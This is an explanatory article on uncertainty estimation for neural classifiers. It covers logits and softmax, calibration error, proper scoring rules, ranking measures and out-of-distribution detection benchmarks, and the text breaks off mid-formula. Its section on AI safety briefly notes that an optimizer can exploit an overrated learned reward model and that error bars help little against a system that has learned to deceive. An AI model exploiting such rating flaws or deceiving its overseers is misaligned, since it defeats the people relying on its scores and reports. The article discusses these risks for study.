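# Uncertainty Estimates in Deep Learning: Classifier Logits, Bayesian Neural Networks, and Their Limits for Language Models

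## Classifiers, logits and what an uncertainty estimate is for

Uncertainty quantification is the branch of machine learning that estimates how likely a model's prediction is to be wrong. It matters most for deep neural networks, which learn from examples to label images or diagnose disease, and which can make a mistake while reporting near-certainty. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) point out in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that a wrong answer with 95% confidence may go unquestioned, while reported doubt lets a person step in. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, reproduce two test photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, that a strong network of the time mislabelled, one as "typewriter keyboard" with 83% confidence and the other as "stone wall" with 88%.

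Most of the methods were developed for classifiers, networks that choose one answer from a fixed list. Language models are also classifiers, because they choose the next word fragment from a very long list.

### From an input to a probability

A network that sorts photographs into cats, dogs and foxes takes the brightness values of the pixels as its input. These numbers pass through a series of layers, each of which multiplies them by adjustable weights, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function. The last layer produces one score for each class. These unnormalised scores are usually called logits, as in the textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024).

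A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For class k, with logits z and K classes in all:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Suppose that one photograph yields logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for fox.

| Class | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability | Loss if this is the true class |
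|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4 | 54.60 | 0.84 | 0.17 |
| Dog | 2 | 7.39 | 0.11 | 2.17 |
| Fox | 1 | 2.72 | 0.04 | 3.17 |

The exponentials add up to 64.71, so the probability of cat is 54.60 divided by 64.71, which is 0.84. The network predicts the class with the highest probability, cat, and its confidence is that probability, 0.84. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. Cat's logit is 2 higher than dog's, so cat is exp(2), or about 7.4, times as probable as dog. Logits of 104, 102 and 101 would give the same probabilities.

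The last column of the table shows the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the true class. It is small when that probability is high and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Training minimises the average NLL over a large set of photographs labelled by people, which amounts to choosing the weights that make the observed labels most probable. Many texts call the same quantity the cross-entropy loss, and *A survey and taxonomy of loss functions in machine learning* (2023) explains why the two objectives are equivalent.

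*Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) shows that the loss equals the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits, minus the logit of the true class. In the example, that is 4.17 minus the true class's logit. The derivative of the loss with respect to each logit is the probability of that class, less 1 if the class is the true one. If the photograph shows a dog, the derivatives are 0.84 for cat, −0.89 for dog and 0.04 for fox. The training algorithm changes the weights to lower the loss, which pushes the cat logit down, pushes the dog logit up by a similar amount, and barely changes the fox logit. It repeats this over the whole training set, usually many times.

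We have good reason to hope that the resulting probabilities are meaningful, because NLL is a proper scoring rule. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, define this as a loss whose expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. If 84 of every 100 photographs like this one show cats, a probability of 0.84 for cat gives the lowest average loss in the long run. But this holds over all the photographs the network might see, and training uses a finite sample. On a training photograph that the network already classifies correctly, the loss keeps falling as the probability it gives the correct class rises towards 1, whether or not new photographs warrant that much confidence.

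This is why researchers use held-out data, labelled examples that the network was not trained on. They use some of it to tune a method and the rest to test it. They can check, for instance, whether answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, a property called calibration.

### Noise, ignorance and distribution shift

We can't tell from a confidence of 0.84 why it is not higher. Hüllermeier and Waegeman distinguish two reasons. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and *epistemic* uncertainty comes from missing knowledge and could be reduced with more data. Their example compares guessing whether a flipped coin will land heads or tails with guessing whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure about both, but a dictionary would settle the Swahili question, while no further study would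 settle the coin flip in advance.

The cat photograph could be an example of either kind of uncertainty. It may be so blurred that people would disagree about what it shows, or it may show a breed that hardly appears in the training set. Softmax can return the same three probabilities in both cases.

The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on how the problem is set up. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example in which two classes overlap when a single feature describes each object but separate cleanly once a second feature is added, so the noise that looked irreducible came from a missing measurement. Gillis and Trappenberg treat the split as a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as either kind depending on the type of model and the features it receives.

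Ignorance is most dangerous under distribution shift, when the conditions a model operates in differ from its training data. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car trained on the roads of San Francisco that meets snow in a Boston winter. Its training data hardly contained any. Engineers who foresee the move can collect pictures of snow. Unforeseen shifts are harder to handle, and a good test result on held-out data from San Francisco does not guarantee that the car's predictions or its uncertainty estimates will be accurate under them.

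### Three decisions that need an estimate

If a system must always answer immediately, the source of its uncertainty may not matter. Hüllermeier and Waegeman observe that distinguishing between sources becomes useful when the system has other options, such as declining to answer or gathering more data. Most of the research concerns three such decisions, and an estimate that works well for one can fail for another.

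**Abstaining.** *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Deep Learning* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a diagnostic system that refers uncertain cases to a medical expert, and a car that warns its driver to take over in bad weather. This decision requires ranking the inputs by how likely the model is to be wrong. The reason for the doubt doesn't matter, because a blurred scan and an unfamiliar disease should both go to the doctor. Hofman and colleagues prove that, to keep the average loss low as it declines more cases, a system should first decline those with the highest expected loss, measured in the same way as in the final evaluation. If only the number of errors counts, the right score for the cat photograph is one minus the confidence, or 0.16. The quality of that score depends on the accuracy of the model's probabilities. A hospital that wants to refer every case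 with more than a 5% chance of error needs those probabilities to be accurate as well as correctly ordered.

An ordinary classifier's scores already work fairly well for deciding which inputs to decline. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared a single network with a range of dedicated uncertainty methods on ImageNet. They let each decline a growing share of the test images and measured its accuracy on the rest. The single network was highly competitive. This counts against Rudner and Toner's claim that there is no particular reason to believe an answer scored at 99.9% is more likely to be right than one scored at 95%. On familiar kinds of input, answers with higher scores do tend to be right more often, even where the percentages are inaccurate.

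**Flagging an unfamiliar input.** Their criticism is much stronger for this use. They describe a classifier that reads handwritten zip codes and is given an image of a squashed bug. It has ten outputs, one per digit, and their probabilities must sum to one, so no output can mean "none of the above". Adding such a class does not help much, since nobody has training data for everything that might fall into it. Likewise, the cat, dog and fox network still divides a total probability of one among the three animals when it is shown a bicycle.

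Flagging requires a score that is high for the bicycle and low for a blurred cat, but the softmax probabilities may be more uncertain for the blurred cat. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) demonstrates this problem with networks trained on handwritten digits, some deliberately ambiguous. The entropy of the softmax output, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes, was reliably high for ambiguous digits. For pictures of clothing, which were not in the training data, the entropy could be anywhere from low to high, depending on which of several networks trained on the same data produced it.

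In the benchmark by Hofman, Damke and colleagues, the single network that had done so well at abstaining clearly lost to ensembles (groups of separately trained networks) at telling ImageNet photographs from images of textures and from wildlife photographs of other species. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) found in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* that their best method for detecting corrupted images could not tell right from wrong predictions among ordinary images. The method uses the distance between an input's internal features and those of the training classes. The researchers had tuned it on corruptions of one severity, and its advantage in detecting corrupted images vanished at the next level up.

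Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that uncertainty and unfamiliarity are different properties, so a detector that uses uncertainty as a proxy for unfamiliarity will make errors that neither a larger model nor a better epistemic estimate can remove. The benchmark gains from ensembles are compatible with this, because ensembles make uncertainty a better proxy on the kinds of unfamiliar image that the benchmarks contain.

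**Choosing which data to label next.** Labels are often expensive because an expert, such as a pathologist or a translator, has to supply them. In active learning, developers train a model on a small labelled set, pay for labels on the unlabelled examples that look most useful, and train again. In principle, they should choose those examples by epistemic uncertainty alone, because a label for a photograph too blurred to recognise teaches the model little.

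Hofman and colleagues compared ways to score disagreement among several plausible models and found that the best one depended on the task. One score responds to any difference between the models' probabilities, while another responds only when the models differ on the top class. When the scores were used to choose which images to label, on small collections of digits and medical pictures, the top-class score reached a given accuracy with the fewest labels. The score based on full probabilities was better at flagging unfamiliar images. In a test with an ensemble trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and unfamiliar images from the related CIFAR-100 set, it ranked an unfamiliar image above a familiar one 86% of the time, against 76% for the top-class score.

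The case for epistemic uncertainty in active learning has since weakened. In the 2026 benchmark, which shares three authors with the earlier study, scores for total uncertainty consistently beat epistemic scores on two sets of tabular data. The best strategy there, also one of the simplest, was to take an ordinary network and label the examples with the smallest gap between the top two probabilities (0.73 for the cat photograph). Most of the dedicated methods did not beat an ordinary network given randomly chosen examples. On CIFAR-10 the ensembles came out ahead, but mainly because they are better predictors to begin with. Hofman, Damke and colleagues suggest that aleatoric uncertainty is high near the boundaries between classes, where a label is informative. They leave open whether the principle is wrong or current epistemic estimates are just poor.

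### Why AI safety researchers want such estimates

Rudner and Toner wrote their report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, as part of a series on AI safety. They want systems that "know what they don't know". For example, a car that sounds an alarm in any scene it cannot handle would be useful where it drives well and harmless elsewhere. The alarm has to sound before a failure, but if it sounds constantly, the car is of little use.

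Uncertainty estimates also have a less obvious use in research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. In this research, a network often learns from human judgements to score how good an outcome is, and another system then searches for outcomes with high scores. This search tends to find outcomes that the network has overrated. Error bars on the scores would show where not to trust them and help decide which outcomes a person should judge next.

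A search that finds flaws in the rating may also find flaws in the error bars, and an estimate of how often a system errs is little help in judging one that has learned to deceive. Rudner and Toner stress that no existing method can guarantee reliable estimates without unrealistic assumptions, so a model can still assign high confidence to a wrong answer on an input that nobody anticipated.

### One network or many

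There are two broad ways to estimate uncertainty. One is to use the outputs of a single trained network, correcting them with held-out data where they are misleading. This takes little compute, and many of the methods work on an existing network. But a single network gives only one set of probabilities for the cat photograph, with no indication of how strongly the training data support them.

The other approach is to gather many networks that fit the training data about equally well and measure how much their predictions differ. If three networks each give "cat" a probability of 0.84, their predictions consistently indicate that the photograph is somewhat ambiguous. If they give 0.99, 0.98 and 0.55, the average is again 0.84, but the spread shows that the training data did not determine the answer. The networks may come from separate training runs or, as in Bayesian neural networks, from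 a probability distribution over the weights. In Gillis and Trappenberg's comparison, the strongest estimates come from training several complete networks separately, which is also among the options that require the most computation. Even then, networks trained on the same data can all give the same wrong answer to an unfamiliar input, and measuring their spread would not reveal the error.

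## Measuring whether an uncertainty estimate is any good

A single prediction can't show whether its confidence was right. If a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.84 and the animal is a dog, the probability may still have been right, because predictions made at 0.84 should be wrong about one time in six. Researchers therefore check over many predictions whether the confidences match the frequency of correct answers. They also check whether correct answers got higher confidences than wrong ones, since a model can pass either check and fail the other.

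### Calibration and the reliability diagram

The usual definition of calibration in deep learning comes from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. For a predicted class Ŷ, a confidence P̂ and a true class Y, a network is perfectly calibrated if

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1.

Calibration requires confidence to match accuracy at every level of confidence. This assumes that someone can mark each answer right or wrong, which is easy for class labels and much harder for free text. Calibration also can't be checked directly on a finite test set, because an exact confidence such as 0.8413 may occur only once.

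The standard solution is to group predictions with similar confidence into bins. A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its confidence. The points fall on the diagonal if the network is calibrated and below it if the network is overconfident. Guo and colleagues drew these diagrams for two networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The points for a five-layer network of a 1998 design stayed close to the diagonal. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. The diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large gap may come from only a few images.

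The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. With n predictions in M bins, where B_m is the set of predictions in bin m,

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) × |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|.

Here acc is the share of correct answers in the bin and conf is the average confidence. Each bin's gap between acc and conf counts in proportion to the number of predictions in the bin. Guo and colleagues suggest using the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, when poor calibration in a single confidence range would be dangerous.

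Suppose that a network, call it network A, classifies ten photographs.

| Predictions | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.95 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The ECE is 0.19. If we put the same ten predictions in one bin, the average confidence is 0.85, the accuracy is 0.70 and the ECE drops to 0.15. It drops because Network A is overconfident in the upper group and slightly underconfident in the lower one, and these errors partly cancel in a single bin. Very narrow bins raise the ECE. With one prediction per bin, every accuracy is either 0 or 1, and the ECE for the same ten predictions is about 0.37.

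### How far to trust a measured ECE

Even a perfectly calibrated network could not get an ECE of zero on this test. Its accuracy over six predictions must be a multiple of one sixth, and the nearest multiple to 0.95 is 1. Over four predictions, the nearest possible accuracy to 0.70 is 0.75. Both gaps are 0.05, so the lowest possible ECE is 0.05. ECE adds up absolute gaps, so gaps that arise by chance accumulate rather than cancel out.

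*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) measured how large this bias is in practice by fitting curves to the outputs of ten image classifiers and simulating test sets from them, so that the true calibration error was known. The usual 15 equal-width bins can err in either direction, and their upward bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models. This is a problem because people mostly use ECE to compare models that someone has already tried to calibrate. Bins holding equal numbers of predictions gave consistently less biased results. Accurate networks report confidences close to 1 most of the time, so equal-width bins put nearly all predictions in the top bin.

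The best number of bins grows with the size of the test set. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2024) derives upper bounds on the bias of the estimated calibration error for equal-width and equal-mass bins, and the number of bins that minimises that bias.

Test sets also have to be larger than many people expect. In a simulation by Roelofs and colleagues, detecting a miscalibration of 2% took more than 10,000 examples. With fewer than 500, only a miscalibration above 10% was reliably detectable. A one-point difference in ECE between two methods on a thousand images is therefore weak evidence that either is better. The choice of estimator can also change which correction method is selected. Given three correction methods for each of the ten classifiers, standard ECE selected the same one as the researchers' best estimate of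 the true error only three times. Their own estimator, which uses equal-sized bins and adds more as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next, did so seven times.

A newer method, *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026), avoids bins by fitting a correction to the model's probabilities on one part of the test data and measuring how much it improves a score on the rest. A bad correction can only lower the estimate on average, so the method tends to underestimate calibration error. The paper's benchmark uses real classifiers of tabular data with a known calibration error. In its two-class trials, most estimators that fit and evaluate on the same predictions overestimated the error 69% to 98% of the time. V-ECE was the most accurate of five estimators on problems with more classes, although it typically recovered only about 72% of the absolute error. With two classes, ordinary ECE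 with 15 equal-sized bins was statistically tied with default V-ECE. Equal-sized bins therefore still seem reasonable for a simple check of confidence, provided that the test set is large and the paper states the number of bins.

ECE also checks only the top class's probability, a limitation that no estimator can fix. For the cat photograph from the previous section, it checks the 0.84 and ignores how the network divided the rest between dog and fox. *Extending confidence calibration to generalised measures of variation* (Thompson and Desai, 2026) proposes a similar error for measures that use all the probabilities, such as entropy. On synthetic predictions that were perfectly calibrated by design, this error approached zero as the sample grew, while an earlier entropy-based error did not.

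### Calibrated but useless

Suppose seven of the ten photographs show cats. A model that ignores the picture and always reports 0.70 for "cat" is right 70% of the time, so its ECE is zero. But its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to doubt, because it never changes. In the same way, a weather forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning is well calibrated, but the forecasts don't show which days are more likely to be wet.

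A proper scoring rule addresses this by scoring each prediction against what happened. Under such a rule, as the previous section explained, reporting the true probabilities gives the lowest expected loss. Berta and colleagues call the rule strictly proper if every other report makes the expected loss higher. One example is the Brier score, the squared distance between the reported probabilities and the outcome:

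Brier = Σ_k (p_k − y_k)²,

where y_k is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. For the cat photograph, with probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, the score is 0.04 if the animal is a cat and 1.50 if it is a dog. Lower is better, and researchers average the score over the test set.

The reason it works is easiest to see for a yes-or-no event, with a single squared difference. If the event has a true probability q and the forecaster reports p, the expected score is

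q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term does not depend on p, so the best report is p = q. The expected negative log-likelihood (NLL), −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), is also lowest at p = q, because its derivative with respect to p, (1 − q)/(1 − p) − q/p, is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it. With more than two classes, the expected NLL is still lowest only when the model reports the true distribution.

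The absolute error |p − y| is not proper. Its expected value is q + p(1 − 2q), which for q = 0.7 is lowest at p = 1. A forecaster would therefore get the best expected score by reporting a probability of 1 instead of the true 0.7.

In the expected Brier score above, the term (p − q)² is a calibration error. The term q(1 − q) is small only if the model separates the inputs into groups where the answer is nearly always right or nearly always wrong. Every proper loss splits into a calibration error and a remainder that depends on how informative the predictions are. We can compare network A and the base-rate model with a network B, which is right on all five photographs it gives a confidence of 1.00 and on two of the five it gives 0.40. All three models get seven answers right. The Brier scores below treat each confidence as a forecast that the answer is right, and assume that every confidence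 equals its group's average.

| | Network A | Base-rate model | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Calibration part of the Brier score | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Remainder | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| AUROC for errors | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.86 |

The Brier score distinguishes network B from the base-rate model, which ECE cannot do. Network A has almost the same remainder as the base-rate model, so its varied confidences contain hardly any information, and they are also miscalibrated.

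NLL and the Brier score differ most on confident mistakes. A wrong answer at a confidence of 0.9999 adds 9.2 to the summed NLL but just under 1 to the summed binary Brier score. NLL is therefore the better choice where such mistakes are intolerable, but a few wrong labels in the test set can distort it. Both scores also improve when a model gets more answers right, so a better score does not prove better calibration, and it helps to report accuracy as well.

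### Tests of ranking

A system that refers its doubtful cases to a person mainly needs to give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well it does this. For every possible confidence threshold, the curve plots the share of correct answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing would give a value of 0.5.

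Pairing each of Network A's seven right answers with each of its three wrong ones gives 21 pairs. The right answer's confidence is higher in 4 pairs, lower in 6, and equal in 11. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (4 + 5.5)/21, or about 0.45. The network's confidences are slightly worse than random for finding its errors.

The risk-coverage curve presents the same information in terms of the decision to answer or decline. We sort the predictions from most to least confident, let the model answer only the top share (the coverage), and record the error rate among those answers (the risk). Network B has a risk of zero at 50% coverage and 30% at full coverage. Network A has a risk of 33% at 60% coverage, so declining its least confident cases raises its error rate. The curve depends on accuracy as well as ranking, which suits choosing a system to deploy. AUROC measures only the ranking, but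 each model is tested on its own mistakes, so a model that makes many obvious mistakes can score higher than one that makes a few subtle ones.

Temperature, a single positive number that divides all the logits before the softmax, can change calibration without changing ranking. Suppose network A spread its probability over only two animals in each photograph. A temperature of 3 would turn its confidences of 0.95 and 0.70 into 0.73 and 0.57. The ECE would fall from 0.19 to 0.11, but the AUROC would stay at 0.45 because the order of the predictions would not change.

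With three or more classes, temperature scaling can slightly change how predictions rank by confidence. Logits of 5, 0 and 0 give a confidence of 0.987, just above the 0.982 from logits of 4, 0 and −20. At a temperature of 2, the order reverses, with confidences of 0.859 and 0.881. Such swaps mostly affect predictions whose confidences were already close. A large drop in ECE after temperature scaling is therefore little evidence that the model's confidence better separates correct predictions from errors.

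Much the same holds for flagging unfamiliar images. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) used the top softmax probability as a familiarity score, with and without a tuned temperature. Tuning the temperature raised the AUROC from 88.0% to 88.1% on the CIFAR-10 test with similar-looking unfamiliar images. The largest change in any of the paper's tests was from 85.2% to 87.6%.

### A test in three stages

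A sound test starts with held-out data of the same kind as the training data, split into one part for tuning and one for the final scores. Accuracy, NLL or the Brier score, ECE and a ranking measure together cover the properties described above. If a method does badly on this test, there is little reason to expect it to work under harder conditions.

The next stage uses corrupted versions of the same images, such as blurred or noisy ones, at rising severity. The same measures apply because corruption doesn't change what an image shows, so the labels are still valid. Accuracy will fall, and a good method's confidence should fall with it. In *Soft Calibration Objectives for Neural Networks* (2021), Karandikar, Cain and colleagues plotted ECE at five levels of corruption for two ways of choosing a temperature. Targeting calibration error directly gave lower ECE than the usual method of minimising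 NLL, and the difference was greatest on the corrupted images. Testing at every level matters because a method tuned at one severity may lose its advantage at the next.

The last stage uses out-of-distribution inputs, which belong to none of the classes. Calibration has little meaning for a bicycle shown to a network trained only on cats, dogs and foxes, since every answer is wrong. Papers instead measure how well the score separates such inputs from ordinary held-out ones, usually by AUROC. Many also report the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate (FPR@95), but they differ on which images count as positives. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar images and report the share of unfamiliar images that are also accepted. Zhang and colleagues treat unfamiliar images as the positives and report the share of familiar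 images flagged when the system catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones, so the two figures are not comparable.

The methods being compared should have the same amount of compute at every stage. An ensemble of five networks takes about five times as much compute to train and run as one of them, and a single larger network might have improved just as much with that compute. Results can also vary between training runs. Zhang and colleagues trained each method three times on the smaller datasets and reported the spread, whereas the first version of their benchmark used one run.

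### The standard suites and their flaws

The usual test suites for corrupted images are CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, both from 2019. Ovadia and colleagues also used corrupted images in a large comparison of uncertainty methods that year. ImageNet-C applies 15 types of corruption at five severities to the ImageNet validation images. Testers have full control over the severity, but the corruption is artificial, and snow added by software is a poor substitute for real snow. Models trained on similar artificial distortions may also do well on the suite without handling other kinds of shift any better.

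ImageNet-C also inherits the labels of the original images. Rozumnyi and colleagues cite an estimate that about 6% of ImageNet's validation labels are wrong. A network that always named the true class with 99% confidence would then appear to be right about 94% of the time. The label errors alone would make it look overconfident by five points, which is more than many of the differences between calibration methods.

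OpenOOD is the most widely used benchmark suite for detecting unfamiliar images. Version 1.5 came out in June 2023, and Gitpedia's *OpenOOD* (2021), a mirror of the project's code page, still listed it as the latest release in June 2026. Version 1.5 fixed a serious flaw in the first version that let some methods train on outlier images from the same classes that appeared in the test. It also provides separate unfamiliar images for tuning, whereas earlier studies had often tuned on the test images.

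OpenOOD divides its unfamiliar images into near and far sets. In the original *OpenOOD* (2022), near sets differed from the training data only in their classes, while far sets also differed visibly in style. Version 1.5 sorts the ImageNet sets by how difficult they are for existing detectors, so part of the large difference between near and far results on ImageNet comes from the sorting itself.

Zhang and colleagues found that no method was best on every test. ASH, which alters a network's internal activations, reached an AUROC of 95.7% on ImageNet's far sets, against 85.2% for the plain softmax probability. On the near sets for CIFAR-10 it reached only 75.3%, against 88.0% for the softmax. All methods did considerably worse when the familiar images included corrupted or restyled ones, which a good detector should accept. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection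 Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) points out that the familiar and unfamiliar images in that test may still differ in style as well as class. Its own benchmark takes both from the same altered versions of ImageNet, so they differ only in class.

Several popular collections of "unfamiliar" images are also contaminated with objects from the ImageNet classes, so a detector loses points for correctly accepting them. NINCO, one of OpenOOD's near sets, is a hand-checked alternative, but *ICONIC-444* (2026) notes that it has only 5,879 images in 64 classes. The same paper warns that the huge image collections used to pretrain some models may already include pictures like the test images, which inflates those models' scores.

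Rozumnyi and colleagues built a much harder test from mislabelled ImageNet images. They examined 2,597 validation images that an earlier relabelling project had been unable to assign to any class, and kept the 655 that clearly showed something outside the 1,000 classes. They then tried 21 detectors on a strong image classifier. The best result on each test set still missed 17% of the NINCO images and 65% of the new ones. Human labellers had once accepted the new images as members of an ImageNet class, so the 65% figure is closer to a worst case than to a typical error rate.

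How hard the new set looks also depends on the measure. On an older test set, IN1k-OOD, the best detector let through only 48% of the unfamiliar images, yet the best AUROC was about the same on both sets, at 84% on the new one and 83% on IN1k-OOD. By AUROC alone, the two sets would seem equally hard.

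## Reading uncertainty from a classifier's logits

The uncertainty estimates that need the least computation use only the logits that a trained classifier already produces. We combine the logits into one score, set a threshold, and let the system decline or flag any input whose score indicates too much uncertainty. This needs no retraining and leaves the network's predictions unchanged. Researchers have proposed dozens of such scores, most of them variations on a few simple formulas.

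### Five scores from the same three logits

The cat photograph had logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for fox. The table gives five scores for it, before and after we subtract 3 from every logit.

| Score | Formula | Logits 4, 2, 1 | Logits 1, −1, −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | largest p_k | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Margin | largest p_k − second-largest p_k | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Entropy | −Σ_k p_k ln p_k | 0.52 | 0.52 |
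| Maximum logit | largest z_k | 4 | 1 |
| Log-sum-exp | ln Σ_k exp(z_k) | 4.17 | 1.17 |

The maximum softmax probability is the network's confidence. The margin, which Gillis and Trappenberg list as "best-versus-second-best", is small when the two highest-scoring classes are close. Entropy is measured in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms. It ranges from 0, when one class has all the probability, to ln 3, or 1.10, when three classes share it equally. Entropy is the only one of the five that rises with uncertainty.

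Confidence, margin and entropy usually agree on which prediction is more uncertain, but they can differ. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give the same confidence (0.5) as 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The first set is more uncertain by margin (0 against 0.25), but the second is more uncertain by entropy (1.04 nats against 0.69).

The log-sum-exp is the logarithm of the softmax's denominator, and it is never far above the maximum logit. The energy score is the negative of this value, −4.17 for the cat photograph, so a high energy marks an input as unfamiliar.

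### What softmax discards

Subtracting 3 from every logit changes the last two scores but not the first three, because softmax discards the overall level of the logits. That level may help identify unfamiliar inputs. For example, a photograph of a bicycle may contain few of the features that the network learned to associate with animals, so all three logits may be low. The confidence in "cat" can still be high if the cat logit is higher than the other two.

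*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) makes this argument with an identity. The logarithm of the confidence equals the maximum logit minus the log-sum-exp, which for the cat photograph is 4 − 4.17 = −0.17, the logarithm of 0.84. Both terms tend to be higher for familiar inputs, so subtracting one from the other removes much of the signal. In the paper's example, a network trained on CIFAR-10 had a confidence of 1.0 on a CIFAR-10 test image and 0.99 on a picture of a house number, but the log-sum-exp was 11.19 for the first and 7.11 for the second.

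"Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" describes the energy score as provably aligned with the density of the inputs, meaning how common such inputs are in the training data, but the training loss doesn't guarantee this. A training step on a correctly classified photograph does tend to raise its log-sum-exp, because it raises the top logit and lowers the others. But the negative log-likelihood is the same for logits of 4, 2, 1 and logits of 1, −1, −2, so the loss doesn't fix their overall level, and ordinary training includes no unfamiliar images. We therefore have to test for each network whether the log-sum-exp separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs.

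The maximum logit has a more practical justification when there are many classes. Suppose developers split "cat" into two similar breeds, and both get a logit of 4. The photograph is as familiar as before and the maximum logit is still 4, but the confidence drops from 0.84 to 0.46. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, which proposed the score in 2019, reports that the score beat the maximum softmax probability with networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and on a large collection of scenes. The paper does not claim that the score is mathematically novel, but recommends it as a better baseline for large problems.

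### The softmax baseline and the energy score in tests

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, ran the first systematic test of the maximum softmax probability. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), they also coined the term "out-of-distribution detection". They trained ordinary classifiers on images, text and speech, and checked whether confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC for detecting wrong answers was 93% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100, where the network made four times as many errors. They then mixed the original test data with data from other sources.

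| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | AUROC | Average confidence on the unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Photographs of scenes | 95% | 72% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | Photographs of scenes | 91% | 56% |
| Handwritten digits | Characters from typefaces | 85% | 92% |
| Handwritten digits | Random noise | 90% | 91% |
| Words in newspaper text | Words in weblogs | 61% | 93% |

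The confidences are badly wrong as probabilities. A digit classifier gave random noise 91% confidence, but it usually gave real digits more, so ranking inputs by confidence still worked. The weakest result came from the weblogs, whose language is close to that of newspapers. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried scoring inputs by the divergence of the probabilities from an equal split, which is equivalent to using entropy, and the results were close to those from the maximum probability.

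Liu and colleagues compared energy with the softmax confidence baseline on a wide residual network, a common image classifier at the time. They trained the network on CIFAR-10 and tested it on six sets of unfamiliar images. At a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar images, softmax confidence accepted 51.0% of the unfamiliar ones on average, and energy accepted 33.0%. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, the figures were 80.4% and 73.6%.

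The gain on CIFAR-10 is much smaller when measured by AUROC, which rose only from 90.9% to 91.9% and fell on two of the six sets. Softmax confidences cluster near 1 for both familiar and unfamiliar images, so a threshold that accepts 95% of the familiar images also accepts many unfamiliar ones. Energy scores are more spread out and help most at that threshold.

Retraining had a much larger effect than the choice of score. When Liu and colleagues continued training the CIFAR-10 network with a huge collection of web images as examples of unfamiliar input, the share of unfamiliar test images wrongly accepted as familiar fell to 3.3% with energy and to 8.5% with a similar method based on softmax. The collection is so broad that it probably contains images much like the test images, so these figures may overstate how well both methods work.

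### ODIN and the Mahalanobis distance

ODIN adds two steps to the softmax baseline. It divides the logits by a large temperature, and it changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the network's confidence, then scores the altered image. Confidence tends to rise more for familiar images, which makes them easier to separate from unfamiliar ones. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced ODIN, reports that the method cut the share of unfamiliar images accepted from 34.7% to 4.3%. But ODIN needed unfamiliar images to choose the size of the pixel change, and *Generalized ODIN* (2020) points out that it chose the size separately for each unfamiliar dataset in the benchmark. In Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison, ODIN accepted 35.7% of unfamiliar images, slightly more than the plain energy score did.

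The Mahalanobis score uses a network's internal features instead of its logits. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) computes the average feature vector μ_c of each class and a covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, that describes how the features vary around those averages. For an input with features f, the score is the smallest value over the classes of

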